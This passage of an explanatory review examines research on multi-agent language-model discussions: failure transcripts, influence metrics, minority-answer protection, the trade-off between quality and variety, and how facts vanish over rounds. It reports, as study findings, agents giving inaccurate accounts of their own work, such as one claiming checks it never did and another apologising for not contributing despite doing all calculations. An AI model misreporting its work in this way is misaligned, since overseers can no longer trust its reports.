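Li and colleagues print a SIMAS discussion in which the group never had the right answer to lose. Three agents, Bob, Charlie and Diana, had to find the zeros of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x modulo 5. In arithmetic modulo 5, only the remainder after division by 5 matters, so there are just five values of x to try:

| x | Value of the polynomial | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
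| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 32 + 24 + 4 + 4 = 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 243 + 81 + 9 + 6 = 339 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,024 + 192 + 16 + 8 = 1,240 | 0 |

The zeros are 0 and 4, which was one of the four options. The discussion went as follows:

1. In round one, Bob posted the question, Charlie proposed trying every value, starting with 0, and Diana correctly ruled out 1.
2. In round two, Bob announced that 0 was a zero and asked Diana to try 2. Charlie wrote that the result would be interesting to see. Diana then calculated 2³ + 2 × 2 + 1 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 3, and ruled out 2.
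3. In round three, Bob declared 0 the only zero of x³ + 2x + 1 and praised the group's thorough analysis. Charlie and Diana thanked the others.

Diana used the wrong polynomial but happened to reach the right conclusion about 2. The group failed because nobody tried 3 or 4, although Bob had listed both and later reported that neither was a zero. Bob's conclusion is also wrong for the new polynomial, x³ + 2x + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when x is 0 and has no zeros modulo 5.

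Only two of the nine messages contain a calculation. The agents divided the job instead of each attempting it, so there was no second solution to compare with the first. Every SIMAS agent receives the whole history, including the original polynomial, so forgetting the question is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues call this failure fragmented reasoning and attribute it to the lack of a step where an agent checks and combines the partial results.

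Their second transcript ends with a right answer, but much of its text is unnecessary. The task, known as "Two Sum", is to write a program that finds which two numbers in a list add up to a target. One agent suggested the standard method in round one, and another wrote working code at the start of round two. Five of the nine messages came after that. A third agent wrongly objected that the program would mishandle repeated numbers, and said it needed a check for empty lists. The agent that wrote the code thanked it and added the check, although the original program already returned the correct result for an empty list.

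Li and colleagues chose both transcripts as illustrations and did not count how often such discussions occur. The transcripts therefore show that these failures happen, but not that they explain Llama's steep decline in larger groups.

### Stated reasons and real causes

In the last round of the polynomial discussion, the agent Diana apologised for not having contributed, although it had done the only two calculations. Since an agent can misreport what it did, its explanation of why it changed an answer also needs outside evidence. The agents in *Stay Focused* ran at a setting where the same prompt can produce different answers, so a change may be partly random even when the agent attributes it to another agent's argument.

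Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, point out that agreement can come from imitation or from one dominant agent. They propose to detect this by following how positions move:

- *Engagement* is high when agents change position and give good reasons for doing so.
- *Responsiveness* is high when those changes bring agents closer to the rest of the group.
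- *Influence asymmetry* is 0 when all agents attract others equally and 1 when a single agent does all the attracting.
- *Balance* is low when disagreement collapses in one round or swings back and forth.

A language model scores the quality of the reasons. Pitre and colleagues report that these measures match human judgements of debates better than consensus does, and that they are associated with right answers on questions with known answers.

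The measures still record the order of events, not their cause. On multiple-choice questions, an agent gets credit for influence whenever another agent adopts its answer from the previous round. In the arithmetic example, if A moves from 47 to 23 after reading B and C, both get credit, even if A found its mistake by rereading its own working. This is realistic, because Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents improved at least as much when they saw only their own earlier answers.

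A more direct test would rerun the same turn many times with one message from another agent changed. If the agent switches its answer just as often when the message keeps its conclusion but has nonsense in place of its argument, the argument did not cause the switch. If the agent switches just as often when the whole message is removed, the conclusion did not cause it either.

### Protecting a minority answer

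*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea behind Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning, but has a language model choose which answers to pass on. After each round, another copy of the model reads every answer and lists the agents that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The script passes on only those agents' messages, word for word, along with the current majority answer and a score for how uncertain each agent was, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

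In one arithmetic discussion, two agents answered 117 and one correctly answered 124. The group ended with 117 in ordinary discussion but moved to 124 with the filter. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks for groups of four, in percent.

| Model | Vote, no exchange | Ordinary discussion | Passing on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
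| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

The new method beats voting by one to six points. But Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for every form of discussion, and in practice no one would know which round that was. This favors discussion over voting and could account for the smallest gains.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping answers that disagree. With Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary discussion scored 46.3% on arithmetic, less than a single agent, and the new method scored 79.7%. Reversing the filter to keep the most similar answers still scored 73.0%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary discussion scored 63.7%, the new method 74.7% and the reversed filter 68.0%, so keeping disagreement accounted for a larger share of the improvement. The filter removed up to 32% of the messages but made discussions about 9% slower on average.

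Showing agents the minority's answer helps only if they can tell when it is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, the minority was right in only about a quarter of the splits, so always siding with it would have cut accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 19 points. The paper proposes a system that leaves the discussion unchanged and decides afterwards whether to overturn the vote.

It does so with a small statistical model trained on 22 features of each discussion. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes, and the other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The system overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 questions. This raised accuracy from 74.3% by 1.71 of a possible ten points. When GPT-4o read the discussions and decided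 for itself, it recovered 70 right answers but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

The agents' behaviour was more useful than the ratings of their arguments, with gains of 1.25 and 0.57 points respectively when each was used alone. The overall gain is probably somewhat inflated, because a separate threshold was chosen for each set of questions using the same predictions that produced the reported scores. A single threshold for all the sets gave a gain of 1.08 points.

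The largest gain, eight points, came on school maths, where the majority vote scored only 70.8%. In tests by Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, one of the three agents, working alone solved 93.2% of problems from the same collection. Either the 137 problems in He's sample were unusually hard or something went wrong in recording the answers. In either case, the majority vote would get far fewer answers wrong on an ordinary set of problems, leaving the system fewer to correct.

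## Open-ended tasks: quality against variety

A request for a research idea or a farewell letter has no single right answer, so agreement among agents is not a sign that they have found one. Agreement can even make the results less useful, since someone who runs the same discussion five times to collect ideas gains little if every run ends with the same idea. That person needs variety across runs, which does not necessarily increase or decrease with variety within a discussion.

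### The Vendi score

The most common measure of variety in this research is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023. Given G outputs, a script uses their embeddings to calculate how similar each pair is, normally from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The script puts these similarities in a grid with G rows and G columns and divides every entry by G. The grid has G eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_G, which add up to 1 and roughly describe how much of the set each separate theme accounts for. The score is

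exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λ_G ln λ_G))

It is 1 when all the outputs are identical and G when they are wholly different. For five outputs, some possible scores are:

| Five outputs | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three copies of one idea, two of an unrelated one | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.96 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.7 | 0.76, then 0.06 four times | 2.42 |
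| All unrelated | 0.2 five times | 5 |

The highest possible score depends on the number of outputs, so a score for five texts is not comparable with a score for 50.

### Better outputs that are more alike

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured quality and variety across runs on four tasks: proposing a scientific idea from one keyword, writing an argumentative essay, solving a household problem with a few odd objects, and creative writing. Five copies of one model answered independently, then discussed their answers for two more rounds. Another copy picked the best final answer. The researchers ran each method 15 times per prompt and measured variety by calculating the Vendi score for three sets of five outputs. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, graded quality.

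Each cell below gives quality out of 100, then variety out of 5, for Gemma-3-12B.

| Method | Science ideas | Essays | Household problems | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75.3 / 2.69 | 82.1 / 1.71 | 76.9 / 1.67 | 78.0 / 2.64 |
| Self-correction | 81.8 / 2.72 | 83.9 / 1.77 | 78.9 / 1.67 | 80.2 / 2.57 |
| Best of five answers, no exchange | 76.3 / 2.66 | 82.4 / 1.72 | 77.4 / 1.66 | 80.9 / 2.61 |
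| Discussion | 82.5 / 2.44 | 84.9 / 1.68 | 81.1 / 1.60 | 84.3 / 2.58 |
| Creative-MAD (described below) | 82.2 / 3.51 | 85.1 / 1.92 | 80.2 / 1.82 | 84.2 / 2.98 |

On science ideas, discussion raised quality by 7.2 points over a single answer but lowered variety from 2.69 to 2.44. If all pairs of outputs were equally similar, that drop would correspond to similarity rising from about 0.65 to 0.70. Picking the best of five independent answers left variety at 2.66, so most of the loss came from the exchange between agents rather than from selection.

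The other three losses are small, and some are no larger than the spread between repeated sets of outputs. But variety was lower with discussion than with a single answer in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, by 0.01 to 0.47.

Discussion probably improves the quality of these texts, but the size of the gain is harder to determine. On a sample of 50 science prompts answered by Qwen3-8B, discussion scored 7.2 points higher than a single answer with the main grader, but 2.0 points higher with GPT-5.4 and only 1.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81% of 120 comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

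Discussion also took 16 model calls, compared with six for the alternative without an exchange. Self-correction scored nearly the same on science ideas and lost no variety, though discussion did much better when the grader compared outputs in pairs.

Some of the convergence may come from the instructions. In each exchange, agents were prompted to combine the best elements of the others' ideas into a "stronger concept". The prompt also included a request for a "highly original" answer, which could raise the originality grade even without useful input from other agents.

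### Adding exchanges or agents

Nguyen and colleagues then varied the length of the discussion, using five copies of Qwen3-8B. The first row gives the result of picking the best of five answers without any discussion.

| Exchanges | Science ideas: quality | Variety | Household problems: quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | 2.58 | 66.9 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 69.9 | 2.54 | 67.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 2.47 | 76.3 | 1.48 |
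| 3 | 75.8 | 2.43 | 78.0 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 2.40 | 78.5 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 2.38 | 79.4 | 1.40 |

They also varied the number of agents, keeping two exchanges.

| Agents | Science ideas: quality | Variety | Household problems: quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.8 | 2.54 | 75.1 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 2.47 | 76.3 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 2.42 | 76.6 | 1.46 |

Adding exchanges improved the quality of science ideas far more than adding agents did, for a similar loss of variety. Going from one exchange to five raised quality by 8.1 points and lowered variety by 0.16, while going from three agents to seven raised quality by only 0.6 points and lowered variety by 0.12. The differences in variety between neighbouring rows are often small enough to be due to chance, so the steady trend is better evidence than any single step.

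Quality kept rising here, whereas accuracy in experiments with right answers often levelled off or fell after a few rounds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the fair-game theorem of Choi and colleagues covers agents that choose among a fixed set of answers and count how often each appears. A story or a research idea can improve by degrees, so the theorem does not apply and does not rule out improvement. Quality may have risen because agents can recognise and combine good ideas more easily than they can invent them.

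### Thinking styles and distant answers

In Creative-MAD, the remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose, each agent keeps its own thinking style (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) throughout the discussion, and the prompt repeats that style at every exchange. After each round, a script compares the embeddings of the answers and sends each agent only the two that differ most from its own.

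Averaged over the four tasks, variety was higher than in ordinary discussion, by 26% with Qwen3-8B and 23% with Gemma. Quality was about the same in most cases, although the score for Qwen's science ideas dropped from 74.0 to 71.5. Agents also read about 30% fewer tokens because they saw two answers instead of four.

To test how the choice of answers affects variety, the researchers kept the thinking styles and changed which two answers each agent received. On science ideas, Qwen's variety score was 2.75 when agents received the two answers most similar to their own, 2.88 with two random answers and 3.04 with the two most different. Ordinary discussion scored 2.47, so about half of the gain appeared even with the most similar answers. On household problems, the scores were 1.52, 1.59 and 1.67 in the same order, compared with 1.48 for ordinary discussion, so the choice of answers accounted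 for more of the gain.

The experiment lacks a control in which five agents with different thinking styles never exchange answers. Different styles could raise variety across runs even without discussion, because the judge might pick the analogical agent's idea in one run and the practical agent's in the next.

Human readers found the Creative-MAD outputs more varied than those of ordinary discussion on 35 of 40 prompts. They judged quality a tie on 21 prompts, preferred Creative-MAD on nine and preferred ordinary discussion on ten. Only one person assessed each prompt, so this is a small check.

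Some of the new variety was useless. One task was to work out how to carry an antique lamp, too big for the available backpack, using the backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. The answer included the line "The backpack is not a container but a support structure" but no explanation of how to carry the lamp. In another case, a request for a haiku produced an essay about haiku. An embedding measure gives such answers high scores because they are unlike the others.

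Using different models may be a simpler way to increase variety. On household problems, ordinary discussion among five agents running on Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo scored 2.63 for variety, while Creative-MAD with copies of one model never exceeded 2.20. The discussion still scored below the best of five independent answers from the same mix of models, which reached 2.89. Adding thinking styles and selective reading to the discussion raised its score to 3.08.

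### Must agreement make every run the same?

Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that falling variety within a discussion necessarily lowers variety across runs. It goes like this:

1. As the agents in each discussion grow alike, the judge has a narrower range of answers to choose from.
2. The final outputs of separate discussions therefore grow more similar to one another.
3. As their similarities approach 1, the Vendi score across runs approaches 1.

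The second step does not follow from the first. Suppose five groups discuss the same story prompt, and each settles on a single plot that differs from the other groups' plots. Variety is then 1 within each discussion, the minimum, and 5 across runs, the maximum. The reverse is also possible. If every group ends with the same five different plots and the judge always picks the one about a shipwreck, variety is 5 within each discussion and 1 across runs.

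The proof excludes the first case only by assuming that all the discussions converge on the same region of possible outputs. Nguyen and colleagues assert this without deriving it from their other conditions, which are that the runs are independent and use the same prompt. Under those conditions, different groups could still converge on different regions by chance.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how a group settles on an answer. Suppose a single agent writes about a shipwreck with probability 0.4 and about each of three other plots with probability 0.2. If five agents adopt the most common plot in their first drafts, with ties settled at random, they choose the shipwreck in 51% of runs, so variety across runs falls. If they instead adopt the first speaker's plot, they choose the shipwreck in 40% of runs, and their answers vary across runs as much as a single agent's would, even though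 all five agree within each run.

The urn model of Choi and colleagues behaves like the second case, because its agents grow more alike while the average belief in each answer stays constant. Over many runs, a randomly chosen agent's final answers are therefore as varied as its first answers.

A further experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fits this reasoning. They repeated the test with sequential discussion, in which later speakers can build on the first. Qwen's variety scores were 2.54 on science ideas and 1.52 on household problems, the same as for its single answers. Quality was also higher than in simultaneous discussion, at 75.5 and 78.5. The researchers take the experiment as evidence that the trade-off does not depend on the form of discussion, but in these figures discussion did not reduce variety compared with a single agent. The gap between sequential and simultaneous discussion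 is small enough to be due to chance, and nobody measured whose idea the groups adopted.

Variety across runs fell in these tests, so it is still reasonable to assume that separate runs of simultaneous discussion move toward similar answers. This depends on the particular models and prompts, and experiments have to establish it each time.

### Leaders, students and who reads whom

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how roles affect the variety of research proposals. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a machine-learning topic for four rounds, and then one of them wrote a proposal. Each of the 20 topics had 50 discussions, so the Vendi score, which measures variety, could be at most 50 for a topic. The actual scores were around 2 or 3. In pairwise comparisons, the score agreed with the majority of five human annotators 87% of the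 time.

The table gives average variety per topic and two grades out of ten. DeepSeek-V3 also assigned the grades, based on 60 proposals from each kind of group.

| Group | Variety across runs | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 2.76 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Mixed seniority | 2.53 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Leader with two collaborators | 2.29 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Experts from three fields | 2.20 | 8.50 | 6.42 |
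| No distinct roles | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 | 7.03 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority makes proposals more alike. The last row complicates this because one of their comparisons implies a score of 1.66 for groups with no distinct roles, while another gives 3.09. The higher figure seems more likely to be right, since similar groups scored 3.39 and 3.45 when the researchers varied the randomness of the model's output. The lower figure almost exactly matches GPT-5.1's score in a different experiment, so two sets of results may have been mixed up.

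If the figure of 3.09 is correct, the most varied proposals came from agents whose prompts described them all as senior researchers, so seniority by itself would not reduce variety. Another of the paper's experiments supports this, since senior agents in groups without a leader averaged 3.02 and junior ones 2.89. Chen and colleagues accept that expertise alone does not reduce variety and attribute the reduction to its combination with hierarchy.

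In one of their transcripts, a discussion about neuroscience, the leader told one collaborator to cover brain imaging and the other to cover its limits and ethics. Neither collaborator suggested another direction, and the final title combined the leader's themes. Collaborators' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in the student groups. Following a leader explains agreement within one discussion, but it makes separate runs alike only if the leader opens in much the same way each time.

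The paper also warns that dense communication causes premature agreement and recommends letting agents write independently first. But in its own results, variety across runs was generally higher when agents could read everything from the start. The senior agents without distinct roles scored 3.13 this way, compared with 2.67 when they wrote the first round without seeing each other's work, and the score was higher on all 20 topics. In the same two conditions, student groups scored nearly the same (2.24 and 2.20), and GPT-5.1 scored 2.82 and 2.53.

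Blind writing did produce the most varied contributions at the start of a discussion, so the two kinds of variety moved in opposite directions here. This may be because several independent drafts often include the model's most common idea, which the group then adopts, whereas an open discussion can follow an unusual first message. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Chen and colleagues' results on group size also differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues. Average variety rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues call this a loss of efficiency because the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each score measures the variety of 50 proposals, regardless of group size, so there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

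### Critics who bring no rival ideas

Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, found that more feedback makes ideas more varied. In their system, GPT-4o-mini reads ten papers, proposes five research ideas, then criticises and revises those ideas. The researchers varied either the number of critics commenting at once or the number of rounds of criticism and revision. A script then removed ideas whose similarity to another idea exceeded 0.8. The table gives the percentage that remained.

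| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of critics, one revision | 69 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Number of revision turns, one critic | 69 | 77 | 80 | 85 | 86 |

Most of the benefit of extra critics had arrived by three, and a fourth revision turn added little to the third.

These critics comment on a proposal without offering one of their own, so the agent revising it has no rival idea to copy or merge. The critics are also copies of the model that wrote the ideas, so the procedure is closer to self-correction than to discussion. Self-correction did not reduce the variety of science ideas in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues either. Each trial by Ueda and colleagues also starts from a random selection of papers, which gives separate runs different material, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave every run the same prompt.

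The measure may account for part of the rise. Suppose two ideas have a similarity of 0.82. The filter removes one, leaving 50%. If revision adds a few different details and lowers the similarity to 0.79, the filter keeps both and the figure jumps to 100%. The pair's Vendi score would rise only from 1.35 to 1.40. A steady increase in the share of ideas kept could therefore mean that the agents found new ideas, or that they wrote longer and more specific versions of the old ones.

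More variety did not bring clearly better ideas. GPT-4 compared the proposals in a tournament against those from a single round of self-criticism. Proposals from groups with two to four critics took only 41% to 44% of the top ten places, and those with three revision turns took 52%. Giving the critic expertise in another field raised the share to 55% but left variety almost unchanged. Giving that expertise to the agent writing the ideas increased variety, with 81% of ideas surviving, but its proposals took only 45% of the top ten places.

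### Creative ideas judged one at a time

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three or six agents with groups of three or six people on the same six problems, including plastic waste and an imaginary disease that spreads when someone says "sorry". GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style to hide its origin. Five human judges then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness. Its creativity score was the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

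The 4,541 ideas from agent groups averaged 0.297, and the 341 from human groups averaged 0.151. The agents' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful. Agent groups had a smaller advantage over single agents than over human groups. Single agents running on o3 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.306, and the best kind of group reached 0.345. The researchers picked that kind of group after seeing the results, which probably inflates the difference somewhat.

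With GPT-4.1, the form of discussion mattered more. Groups that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, lower than a single agent's 0.253. Groups that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones scored 0.308. With o3, groups scored between 0.322 and 0.345 whichever form of discussion they used. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already gets some of the benefits of discussion from its own reasoning.

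Giving GPT-4.1 different personas drawn from human participants did not make its ideas more creative. The personas lowered average novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585. Groups of six agents did no better than groups of three, scoring 0.271 compared with 0.280.

The study also measured variety within a discussion. Ideas were more creative when the conversation ranged widely than when it stayed close to one theme. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that making agents discuss a wider range of themes would make their ideas more creative.

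These results are consistent with a loss of variety across runs. A group that proposed the same clever scheme every time could earn a high average score for novelty, particularly when judges rate hundreds of ideas per problem and cannot compare each with all the rest. The researchers excluded identical ideas from the analysis, but close variations would remain.

| Study | What counts as variety | Who judges quality |
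|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | differences among final outputs for one prompt | a language model, checked against people |
| Chen and colleagues | differences among final proposals on one topic | the same model that wrote them |
| Ueda and colleagues | share of ideas that are not near-duplicates | GPT-4 |
| Hu and colleagues | range of one conversation, plus the novelty of each idea | five people |

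How much quality appears to be lost for variety depends on the judge. Hu and colleagues' human raters reward novelty and usefulness equally, while the DeepSeek judge gave the student groups the lowest overall grade but the highest grade for workability. Someone choosing a project to carry out might prefer the students' proposals, which were more varied than the experts' and easier to put into practice.

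## How repeated discussion strips detail from answers

The biographies in Du and colleagues' experiments were an early sign that agents drop facts as they discuss. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *LLM Discussion*, which aimed to make agents more creative. With more rounds, the agents' ideas became more original but less developed.

### More original, less developed

Lu and colleagues thought that ordinary discussion suits factual questions, because each agent maintains its own answer and checks the others. For creative tasks they wanted agents to build on one another's ideas, so they divided a simultaneous discussion into three phases:

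1. *Initiation.* In round one, the prompt tells each agent that it is in a group with teammates and asks for ideas.
2. *Discussion.* In the middle rounds, each agent reads the others' latest messages and extends their ideas or adds new ones.
3. *Convergence.* In the last round, the prompt announces that the discussion is ending and asks for a final list of creative answers.

Each agent also has a role, such as environmentalist, futurist or "visionary millionaire", which it keeps throughout and states at the start of each message. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5.

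The tasks came from four tests of human creativity, with extra questions written by GPT-4. Each task was to list unusual uses of an object such as a fork, examples of a category such as round things, similarities between two things such as a book and a magazine, or answers to a scientific problem such as how to improve a bicycle. ChatGPT graded each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for elaboration (how detailed and developed it is). Each cell below gives originality, then elaboration, then the average number of words per idea.

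| Test | Single agent | Ordinary discussion | Three phases with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 3.47 / 3.08 / 14.6 | 3.73 / 3.78 / 23.5 | 4.44 / 4.22 / 27.8 |
| Examples | 2.46 / 1.89 / 1.5 | 2.61 / 1.90 / 2.0 | 3.65 / 2.20 / 8.0 |
| Similarities | 2.66 / 1.99 / 13.3 | 2.81 / 2.61 / 21.6 | 3.29 / 2.52 / 32.0 |
| Scientific problems | 3.18 / 2.77 / 23.1 | 3.52 / 3.45 / 37.4 | 3.95 / 3.47 / 47.2 |

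Discussion therefore produced longer and more elaborate ideas than a single agent did. But when Lu and colleagues varied the number of rounds on the unusual-uses test, more rounds raised originality but lowered elaboration. They settled on five rounds because longer discussions brought no consistent improvement, and on four agents because groups of that size did best overall. The scores in the last column therefore come from a setup that gives up some detail for originality.

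Much of the elaboration may come from the roles. On unusual uses, a single agent with a role scored between 3.39 and 3.98 for elaboration, compared with 3.08 for one without. Agents with roles but without the three-phase instructions scored 4.46, compared with 4.22 for the full system. The request for a final list might lead agents to shorten their ideas, but this is uncertain because the three-phase instructions raised elaboration on the scientific problems.

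The grades are also a weak measure of detail. ChatGPT's grades had a rank correlation with people's of 0.28 for elaboration, compared with 0.52 for originality. People's grades for elaboration had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length, compared with 0.43 for ChatGPT's. One answer to how a donkey and a horse are alike described both as companions on space missions. ChatGPT gave it 1 for elaboration, while ten people gave it an average of 3.88. A lower grade could mean that an idea has lost useful detail or only that it has lost padding.

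### Following single facts

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, avoided this problem by counting facts. They used 710 ethical dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and 1,044 news stories on disputed public issues. Each discussion went as follows:

1. GPT-5 split the background into short, separate facts, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understands or judges the issue.
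2. GPT-5 sorted the facts into four overlapping sets. No set was complete, but together they covered everything.
3. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, to a question such as "Is the author wrong?" It wrote an opening post with instructions to mention all its facts.
4. In each of three rounds, the agents read one another's latest posts and rewrote their own views in a single paragraph.
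5. GPT-5 compared every post with the full list of facts.

The table shows the percentage of critical facts that appeared in at least one agent's post, when every agent could read all the others.

| Model and topic | Opening posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, news | 100 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3, news | 99.9 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
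| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 100 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 99.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 100 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |

An average news story had 8.2 critical facts. After three rounds, the GPT-4.1 agents together mentioned fewer than three of them.

The prompts may explain part of the first drop. The opening prompt required every fact, while later prompts asked agents to keep their facts "as much as possible" and to write naturally. But Wan and colleagues also had agents revise their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2 percentage points of its critical facts when revising alone, compared with 67.8 in discussion. So more than two thirds of the loss in discussion appeared only when agents read one another's posts.

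That comparison does not show why other posts cause the loss. An agent in a discussion has more text to read, more views to answer and more facts to fit into its paragraph. Giving agents posts about an unrelated issue, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did in their accuracy tests, would show how much of the loss comes from the extra reading alone.

The labels for critical facts are also imperfect. When human annotators chose which of two facts was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The result doesn't depend on these labels, however, because facts overall disappeared even faster than critical ones. Only 20.4% of all the facts in the news stories remained after three rounds with GPT-4.1.

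#### One agent and an expired passport

In one dilemma, a woman has booked a week abroad with her boyfriend, whose passport expired in May 2018. She has reminded him several times to renew it, and they have argued about it. She now plans to stop reminding him and to travel alone if necessary.

One agent's opening post included the date, the reminders and the arguments. In round one, the date became "how long his passport's been expired for". From round two on, the agent did not mention the passport. Its last post referred to "numerous reminders" and a trip that matters to both people, but did not say what the boyfriend had failed to do.

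The post grew from about 165 words to about 205, while the number of listed facts in it fell from six to three. The agent used much of the extra space to describe how its opinion had changed and which of the others' arguments it found convincing. A post can therefore lose facts without any drop in its word count.

This case also shows why the group's scores are easier to interpret than those of individual agents. Wan and colleagues score an agent by dividing the number of its original facts that it still mentions by the number of different facts in its original set and its new post combined. This agent kept two of its six facts and picked up one from someone else, so it scored 2 ÷ 7, or 28.6%. An agent that kept all six and learned four more would score only 60%. Learning new facts can't lower the group's score in this way, because the group starts with every fact.

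### How a fact disappears

The prompts and posts suggest how this happens:

1. An agent receives several posts and has to produce one paragraph, so it has to leave something out.
2. It gives space to the positions it is answering, and less to the background.
3. It merges particulars into a general statement, as when a date becomes "how long".
4. In the next round, the agents receive only the new posts. The prompt does not include the original facts again, so a fact missing from every post has almost no way back.

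A fact that only one agent mentions can easily vanish in a single round, while one that most agents mention will probably last. Suppose there are four agents, and each agent's chance of mentioning a fact is 20% times the number of posts in the last round that contained it. If one post contained the fact, the probability that all four agents omit it is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If three posts contained it, that probability falls to 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03.

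Wan and colleagues don't report whether facts given to several agents were more likely to survive than facts given to one, so this step is still an inference. Their data could be used to test it directly, since the average critical fact in a news story appears in about two of the four sets.

The network's effect on the loss gives this explanation some support. In a chain, an agent reads only its immediate neighbours, so it has less to fit into its paragraph. With GPT-4.1 on news, chains kept 69.5% of critical facts after one round, compared with 65.9% when everyone read everyone. By round three, chains had kept less, at 27.3% compared with 32.2%. We would expect this if reading less leaves more room for an agent's own facts but also means that fewer agents repeat each fact.

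The evidence for the merging step is more direct. GPT-5 rated how general each fact was, from 1 for fine detail to 5 for a highly compressed statement. Surviving facts averaged 2.73 and lost facts 2.33. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and part of it may come from the scoring. GPT-5 was told to reject partial matches, so if a post only called the trip expensive, the fact that it cost about $1,000 each would count as lost. That loss matters to someone who needs the price, but the agent has still kept the subject of cost.

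Models also differ in the length of their summaries. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 86.6 words on average, Qwen 133.3 and Gemini 145.7. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's heavy losses, but it doesn't explain why Gemini lost more facts than Qwen despite writing longer summaries.

### Rewriting without a discussion

The 19.2-point loss among agents that read only their own posts shows that rewriting alone removes some detail. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied much longer sequences of rewriting. A model rewrote a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract. A fresh copy of the model then rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps, with each copy given only the latest version. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of 20 texts, six models and three instructions: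 rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

The researchers measured length, reading difficulty, positive tone and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). After many rewrites, these properties often differed from what they were after the first. Difficulty, for example, could stay about the same in the first rewrite and then change greatly in later ones.

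Repeated rewriting by language models does not always shorten a text. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini.

Perez and colleagues describe these changes as a pull towards a value that each model favours for a given task. They fit a straight line to the results,

final length = I + s × initial length

where I and s are constants estimated from the chains. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to a length of I ÷ (1 − s), and the pull is stronger when s is smaller. Suppose that I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. The favoured length is then 500 characters. A text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 800 over one chain and to 560 over a second, while a text of 200 characters grows to 440.

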